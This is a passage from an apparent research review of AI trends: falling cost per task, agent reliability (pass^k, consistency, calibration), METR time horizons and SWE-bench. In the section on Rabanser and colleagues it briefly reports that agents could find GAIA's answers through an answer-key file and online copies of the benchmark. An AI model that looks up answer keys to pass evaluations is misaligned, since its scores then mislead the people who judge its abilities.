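Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record holders per benchmark, so the exact rates are very uncertain, but the cost clearly rose. The leading models were larger and wrote much more reasoning before answering.

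A finished task can cost more even as tokens become cheaper. Suppose GPT-4 answers a short question in 400 tokens. At $60 per million output tokens, the answer costs 2.4 cents. Now suppose o3-mini, at $4.40 per million, uses 10,000 tokens to reason and answer the same question. That costs 4.4 cents. The price per token has fallen almost 14-fold, but o3-mini uses 25 times as many tokens, so the customer pays 83% more.

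The customer may also get a right answer where GPT-4 would have given a wrong one. If GPT-4's answer was good enough, a cheaper 2024 model could have produced a similar one in about 400 tokens for a fraction of a cent.

AI's progress depended more on higher spending per task in some subjects than in others. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15% more slowly on the mathematics problems and about 19% more slowly on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improved mathematics and programming without raising the cost of each answer as much. If that is right, programmers had less reason than scientists to pay for expensive answers, though the software result again comes from very few models.

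### Ord's argument about agents, and Epoch AI's reply

Costs rise fastest with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by themselves. The philosopher Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that headline results on agents hide a rising cost. The results come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length means the time a skilled human would need.

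Ord proposed an "hourly" cost based on a model's time horizon. If the horizon is two hours, he takes the cost of having the model attempt a task that takes a person two hours and divides by two. We can then compare an agent's hourly cost with an engineer's wage, however long the agent takes.

He read these costs off a METR chart of spending against time horizon. At their cheapest, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. But costs rose steeply as each model neared the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a two-hour task cost $240, the same as the engineer. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

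Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects heavier spending, and that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind it.

Ord called the evidence moderate, but it may be weaker. The chart covers few models, and the correlation relies on OpenAI's expensive reasoning models, whose costs METR had only estimated from o1's prices. Ord suspected the true costs were several times lower. His method also uses the budget available for each task, but an agent that finishes early spends less than that.

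Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that a new ability can be expensive at first, but disputes that it stays expensive. Ord's comparison includes only models that were among the best available when released, so it doesn't show how the cost of the same ability changes afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

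Epoch AI estimated that prices were generally falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It cautioned that much of the saving comes from small models distilled from large ones, and that these small models do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. The cost of dependable performance on a real job may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of a given benchmark score.

The two positions are compatible, and together they can be used to estimate how long cost delays adoption. Suppose an agent can do a job at release, but at four times what the work is worth to the buyer. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the buyer waits log(4) ÷ log(5) = 0.86 years, or about ten months. If it falls tenfold a year, the wait is seven months. The wait would reach two to three years only if the job initially cost a hundred times what it was worth. Ord's prediction that the lag will keep growing holds only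 if starting costs keep rising relative to the value of the work, which his data suggest but do not establish.

### Whether investors paid for the fall

All of these estimates use prices, and a price can fall because the seller accepts a loss. Investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost, so part of the measured progress could be a growing subsidy. A reader, Nils Lehr, raised this objection in a comment to Roodman and Bye.

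A large computing bill, or even a large overall loss, does not show that an AI company loses money on each request, because the company also needs computing power to train its next models. For example, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. To tell whether a company loses money on requests, we would need its margin on serving customers, which AI companies rarely publish for individual models.

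Subsidies can't explain the entire fall in the price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU, which was 208-fold between March 2023 and February 2025. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 at cost and the cost of serving that level of performance had never fallen, Google would have been recovering less than half a cent of every dollar it spent on running Gemini 2.0 Flash. A subsidy of half the cost is easier to believe, but the underlying cost would still have fallen 104-fold, or about 12-fold a year instead of 17-fold.

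Open-weight models provide a better check. Independent hosts such as DeepInfra sell access to models they did not train, so they have no research programme to promote and little reason to serve customers at a loss for long. In the online post, Gundlach and colleagues noted that developers of open models often charged considerably more than the cheapest host did for the same model, which suggests that some developers earned a margin. Yet the cost of a given score fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year among the best value open-weight models. If the hosts roughly covered their costs, a growing subsidy on closed models can explain at most the extra factor of 1.2 to 2.5 attributed to competition in the earlier table.

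Some hosts have their own investors, and some sellers probably price below cost. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a price war among Chinese AI companies that is pushing down token prices. Below-cost pricing is a particular problem for threshold estimates, since a single loss-making offer can set the record low. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a listed price of zero for this reason, but nobody outside a company can tell whether a nonzero price is below cost.

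Subsidies may therefore have somewhat exaggerated how fast prices fell each year, but they cannot have caused most of the fall. They matter more for whether prices will stay low. If prices doubled, a business paying half a cent per task would hardly notice, but one that runs agents all day might.

### Cost per task in late 2026

List prices leave out discounts and give little information about which models customers choose. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, has records of what American businesses pay. According to Roytburg, the average price they paid peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and had fallen 41% to 68 cents by September.

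That drop can be consistent with the flat hedonic index for early 2026, because much of it came after July, when Zhu's main results end. OpenAI did not cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna until the end of July, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Customers also moved to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Switching to a cheaper, weaker model lowers the customer's bill but not the price of constant quality, so a hedonic index would leave it out.

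Recent estimates suggest that the cost of a task at a fixed standard is falling steeply. Roodman estimates an average 13-fold fall per year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a software company's blog post from August 2026, uses Artificial Analysis's measured cost per task and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Zhu's data on the price per completed task cannot confirm either rate or refute Roodman's, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that a task costing $1 in the summer of 2025 cost between 3 and 8 cents a year later. Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost per correct answer is higher.

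The heaviest users still have large bills, even though tasks have become cheaper. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI, though they cut that by nearly 10% in August. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like to stop counting tokens and have business customers pay only for completed work. Under such a contract, OpenAI would pay for long reasoning and failed attempts, and a buyer could compare the price of a task with the wage of the person who does it now.

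## Whether models became more reliable as they became more accurate

People who rely on a model need to know how often it will fail and whether they can predict which attempts will fail. Accuracy rose quickly up to the end of 2024 and has risen since. Reliability has improved in some ways. Models became less sensitive to the wording of a question, and recent ones estimate their own success rate better. But an agent that has completed a long task once still often fails when it tries the same task again.

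### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers measure a model's consistency by giving it the same task several times. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which matters to a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions automatically and keep one that works. A shop whose refund agent handles the same kind of request all day needs pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed.

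If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. In practice researchers don't know p, only that the model succeeded c times in n runs. They therefore work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model succeeds in five of six runs of a task, its pass^4 on that task is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Its pass@4 is 1, because any four of the six runs include at least one success.

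Outcome consistency starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when success is a coin flip:

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Researchers also average this measure over tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. Agent A solves the same 80% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. Agent B solves each task on four out of five attempts.

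| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B looks better to a user who can tell which attempt is good, but much worse to one who has to use whatever it returns.

An agent that fails every task also has a consistency of 1, so the measure can't replace accuracy, though it depends partly on it. An agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², the score it gets when it is equally likely to succeed at every task. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that is almost always right must therefore be consistent, and consistency can be low only at middling accuracy, which is where most agents were in 2024.

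### Customer service agents in June 2024

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k and applied it to customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. Each script allows only one correct outcome, so a program can mark the attempt by checking that the final database matches the correct one and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

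GPT-4o, released a month earlier, did best of the twelve models. It solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single try. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, meaning the average chance of solving the same task in all of eight tries, was below 25%.

GPT-4o therefore resembled neither agent A nor agent B. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had failed the same tasks every time, and 2% (0.612⁸) if it had been equally likely to solve every task. It seems to have solved some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes. The customer's wording also varied from run to run, as it would with real customers, so part of this inconsistency is sensitivity to phrasing.

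Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed attempts at the shop tasks. The script caused four of them. In over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail, and in a quarter it made a wrong decision under the rules. One customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should have included both items in the same exchange. It exchanged one and then could not exchange the other.

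The airline score is probably too low. According to Rabanser and colleagues, later checks found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys.

Single-try accuracy on the shop tasks rose from 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 57% for a version of GPT-4, 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 61% for GPT-4o. Most of the gain came with GPT-4, with little more in the following year or so. The eight-try result covers only mid-2024, so it can't show a change over time.

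### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a trend in reliability across 32 models from 2020 to 2023. Ten were from OpenAI, ranging from small versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were from the open scientific project BLOOM. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and do office tasks such as rescheduling an agenda.

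Zhou and colleagues asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals, admissions of not knowing, and text that did not answer the question. They also asked people how hard the questions looked, because users can work around a model's errors if it fails only on questions that look hard.

Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. The further training also improved reliability by making answers more consistent when prompts were reworded. But wrong answers became more common too, because the share of replies that avoided the question fell by more than the share of correct answers rose. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

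The newer models were still unreliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Human checking did not make up for the errors, because participants in a second survey often accepted wrong answers. Participants checked answers reliably only on easy sums and on many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify.

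Whether this makes a model less reliable depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those it answers. In a hypothetical example, an old model answers 20% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and avoids the other 60%. Its successor answers 60% correctly and 35% wrongly, and avoids 5%. Wrong answers have risen from 20% to 35% of all questions but fallen from half to about 37% of the answers given. A user who acts on every answer will act on more wrong answers with the new model, even though each answer is more likely to be right.

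Avoidance in early models was also rarely a sign of caution. The models often continued the text in a way that didn't answer the question. A GPT-3 user got obvious nonsense where a GPT-4 user might get a plausible mistake. Plausible mistakes are worse for anyone who relies on noticing errors, but the nonsense was not evidence that GPT-3 could identify questions it couldn't answer. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused some of the change by training models to avoid hedging.

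These results stop in 2023 and leave out reasoning models and models that use tools, so they cover only the early part of the period. In that time, models became more accurate and more stable across different wordings of a prompt, but their errors became harder to spot.

### Fifteen models from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the years since. They built agents on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and tested them on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second is the airline half of τ-bench, reduced to 26 tasks without known errors.

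Each agent did every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where its maker allowed it. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model checked the records for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

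These runs yield twelve scores in four groups, which Rabanser and colleagues took from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online record.

| Dimension | Score | What it measures | Range |
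|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure in every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Similar mix of actions in every run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similar sequence of actions in every run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time in every run | 0.68–0.81 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
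| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Closeness of stated confidence to the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy kept when instructions change wording | 0.76–0.96 |
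| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

An agent that is 80% accurate and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports have no discrimination, so they can't help a person choose which tasks to check. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, so reporting 90% confidence lowers the score for a task by 0.81 if the agent fails and by 0.01 if it succeeds.

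The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. The score excludes safety because a disastrous action on one task in a hundred would barely change an average.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and near zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Calibration improved clearly, most of all in Anthropic's models. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several lost accuracy when the same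 instruction was reworded.

Consistency improved least. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a good deal, which makes the cost per task hard to budget. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways of doing a task.

Princeton's scores for the individual agents suggest some link between accuracy and consistency. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87. The ten agents with accuracies between 28% and 71% score from 0.55 to 0.73, and the least accurate, at 17%, scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly. Part of this pattern comes from the formula, which sets a minimum consistency for each level of accuracy. Measured as a share of the distance between that minimum and 1, the top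 four reach roughly 0.71 to 0.80 and the other eleven 0.55 to 0.73. The most accurate agents were thus slightly more consistent than their accuracy alone would explain.

These figures are all a little too high, because five runs are too few to reveal every inconsistency. An agent like B, with a true consistency of 0.36, would on average score 0.49 when measured over five runs.

*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the work, gave a lower range for outcome consistency, 30% to 75%. The formula mistakenly scored a task at zero unless all five runs ended the same way. The result was still a fairly intuitive measure, the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, but it treated agent B's near-misses the same as a coin flip. The team has since corrected the formula and closed several routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file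 containing the answer key and copies of the benchmark online.

Five of the 15 models came out before 2025: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three of them are small, cheap models, and only o1 is a reasoning model. The set leaves out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading general models of 2024, and everything before GPT-4 Turbo. The results for these five show how agents performed in 2024, when overconfidence was common, but not whether reliability rose between 2021 and 2024, because a difference between, say, Claude 3 Haiku and o1 could come from size or reasoning as easily as from date. The slow trend that Rabanser and colleagues report is based largely on models from 2025 and 2026.

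### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues tested models on only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks, so a single task changes a model's score on it by almost four percentage points. They also used only one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, for each benchmark. They acknowledge both limitations and plan to test commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which might behave quite differently.

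Some support comes from medical assessment, a very different job. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study, ran twelve models three times each on automating the work of assessors. Most were highly accurate when they finished, but several did excellently in one run and failed outright in another. Consistency between runs, rather than average accuracy, separated the usable tools from the rest. Three runs per model is a small sample, though a single run could not have shown the inconsistency.

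The choice of scores and weights is partly a matter of judgement. Rabanser and colleagues say they settled the list before running the experiments, so they could not pick measures that made progress look slow. They also invite users to change the weights or drop a measure, since a brainstorming tool, for example, should give varied answers. But consistency and robustness make up two-thirds of the overall score. Consistency hardly improved, and robustness showed little trend because most agents were already near the maximum on two of its three parts. A score that gave more weight to predictability would have risen faster.

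Across the agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but reliability starts higher and so has less room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues concede in their post that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

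A more basic objection is that enough accuracy makes reliability redundant. A model that is always right is also always consistent, and if it fails only one task in a hundred, it may not matter which one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only near perfection, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. For high-stakes work without supervision, they would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before disregarding the pattern of failures, though other jobs demand less. Their answer is right for agents with 80% accuracy, whose consistency can still vary widely, but weaker for jobs in which models already succeed almost every time.

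### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

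The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 successes in a row. These are the five best models and, for comparison, the weakest:

| Model | One try | Same question four times | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
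| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 97% on a single try and 86% on the strictest score. Asking each question four times instead of once lowers their average by about one and a half points. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from grouping the questions into families, where one wrong answer fails the whole family. Kelly and colleagues present the difference as a gap in reliability, but a model that got the same 3% of questions wrong every time, each in a different family, would score only 88% on families.

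In most of the families where a leading model made mistakes, only one variant caused trouble, and it was often the same one for different companies' models. This suggests that the models did not simply lack a skill, because they would then tend to fail the whole family. A single-try average hides this pattern. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three, so a user who tried one of those three would have had no warning of the failure.

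On these questions, consistency rose along with accuracy. After a model got a question right once, the chance that its next three tries would also succeed was 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and over 99% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The apparent contradiction with Rabanser and colleagues may come from the large difference in task length. An agent that needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time finishes without an error in only 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰), so small inconsistencies that hardly matter in a single answer can make a long task fail. Most of the 18 models are also newer than those in Princeton's tests.

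Two features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less to people who work mainly with text. On the families without images, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the 16-try measure. The human comparison is also incomplete, because people working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on a single try but were not tested on 16 tries.

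Buyers can sometimes pay for more consistency by letting a model reason for longer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63% on whole families at its low setting, which used an average of 29 reasoning tokens, and 80.5% at its high setting, which used 6,616. Its score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Gemini 4 Neon did not improve when it used about twelve times as many tokens.

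## Whether 2024 broke the trend in what models could do

In March 2023, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about five minutes, though only half the time. In December 2024, o1 reached nearly forty minutes at the same success rate. METR calls these lengths time horizons and uses them to compare agents with people. The main evidence on whether ability broke from its earlier trend comes from time horizons, a test of bug-fixing, and an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. All three rose quickly in 2024. Whether the rise was a break depends on the starting date chosen for the trend, and the clearest signs of a break come from models released later.

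### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take, METR hires and times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 20, 40 and 80 minutes give a length of 40 minutes. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

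METR then runs the model on each task six times, and a program marks the results. The last step is to fit a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which equals h ÷ 4^(1/β).

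A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an employee's work, because the people METR times have never seen the code before and so work at a speed closer to a new hire's.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. These are METR's original measurements, as Epoch AI lists them:

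| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4–15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5–9.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 4.2–16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 minutes | 2.9–13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, new version | April 2024 | 6.6 minutes | 3.2–12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9–34 |
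| o1, preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12–41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 14–59 |
| GPT-4o, new version | November 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 4.2–18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18–84 |

### Doubling times before, during and after 2024

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

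The doubling time for 2024 depends on which model is the starting point. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew 7.3-fold in 21 months, doubling every 224 days, a little slower than the 198-day doubling time from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nearly all of that growth came in the last eight months. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was barely ahead of the original GPT-4, and from there to o1 the horizon grew sixfold, doubling every 98 days. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which had a longer horizon than the April version, gives a doubling time of 185 days.

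Progress was fast in 2024 after a slow 2023, and the average pace over the two years was about normal. A trend line drawn through the older models in early 2023 would have predicted o1's horizon fairly well.

The pace stayed above average after o1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of 289 minutes, almost five hours, in November 2025. The horizon had doubled every 119 days since o1, compared with every 148 days over the full two years from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to METR's data and placed the bend in October 2024, with growth about 40% faster after it.

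These rates are more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more, because METR counts only successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift all models' horizons together and leave the growth rate unchanged, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

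### What the success rate does to the answer

Half the time is a poor success rate for most work. To see what a stricter standard costs, Ord has proposed a half-life model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The chance of getting through t minutes is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

and the horizon at a success rate p is h × log(1 ÷ p) ÷ log(2). For o1, with h at 39 minutes, the model gives:

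| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | o1's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 39 minutes |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 34 seconds |

METR's measured time horizons shrink more between 50% and 80% success than the half-life model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed the horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the half-life model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For o3, the measured horizons were 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted 30 minutes at 80%.

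The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs would all have the same result on only one task in 32. The half-life model may still describe a single task reasonably well, but a mix of easy and hard tasks produces a shallower curve, which reaches 80% only at a much shorter length.

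Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 gives about half a minute, while the half-life model gives two minutes. METR (2026) estimated that a proper measurement would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

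The time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Users who need more reliability therefore have to wait longer for a model that can do tasks of a given length, and the doubling time can be used to calculate how much longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do 19-minute tasks 50% of the time in June 2024. The first model in METR's data to do 20-minute tasks 80% of the time was o3, ten months later. Under the half-life model, the 50% and 99% horizons are about six doublings apart, which is two and a half years at the recent pace and three and a half at the historical one. Two professionals whose tasks are the same length but who need different levels of reliability can therefore get a good enough model years apart, even if neither is slow to adopt it.

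### Fixing bugs in real software

A team from Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects, in October 2023. The model gets a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a change that passes the tests the real fix passed. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best at launch, solving 2% of the problems. A year later, the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49%.

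Those two scores come from different tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software developers had checked, because some of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. With the same surrounding software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33% of the Verified ones, so changing the test roughly doubled its score.

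The surrounding software mattered even more. Claude 2 had to work from files that a simple search picked out. With the same setup, GPT-4 Turbo solved about 1% of the original problems. In the spring of 2024, Princeton researchers put GPT-4 Turbo inside SWE-agent, a program that let it open files, edit them and run the code, and it solved 12%. Some of the apparent improvement in models in early 2024 therefore came from better software around a model that programmers already had.

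Anthropic's results give a fairer comparison because the company ran several of its models on SWE-bench Verified with the same simple scaffold. Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, solved 22% of the problems. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% and the October version 49%, so the score more than doubled in eight months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, but its October version scored about the same as the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December.

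A commenter in tdo's thread put the best score at about 75% in August 2025. These percentages are a poor guide to whether progress sped up, because nobody had usefully tested models from before 2023 on the benchmark, and early scores near zero don't establish an earlier trend for comparison.

### Epoch AI's test for a break

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period. Few benchmarks stay useful for more than a couple of years, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. The index links them through models that took several. It treats each score as the outcome of a model's ability, θ, and a benchmark's difficulty, b:

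expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all the values at once puts every model on one scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

To look for a break, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted a straight line to their scores, then a line with one bend:

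ECI = A + B × t + C × max(0, t − t₀)

The score rises by B points a year before the date t₀ and by B + C afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for t₀ and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, by odds of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. The bent line also scored better in 90% of randomly resampled datasets on AIC and about 80% on BIC. But Epoch AI counted the date of the bend as a single parameter even though it searched thousands of dates for the best fit, the same problem that weakened Du's test on prices. Counting the date as two parameters would shrink the BIC lead from 3.4 to 0.6, almost a tie, and 17 data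 points are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

Epoch AI's estimate of when the trend broke is also imprecise, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

### Reasoning models and the slow year after GPT-4

Epoch AI noted that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the interval for its date ends before OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024. This may be because the two segments of the fitted line have to meet, so the line cannot jump. If scores did jump in September, the best available fit would start climbing months earlier.

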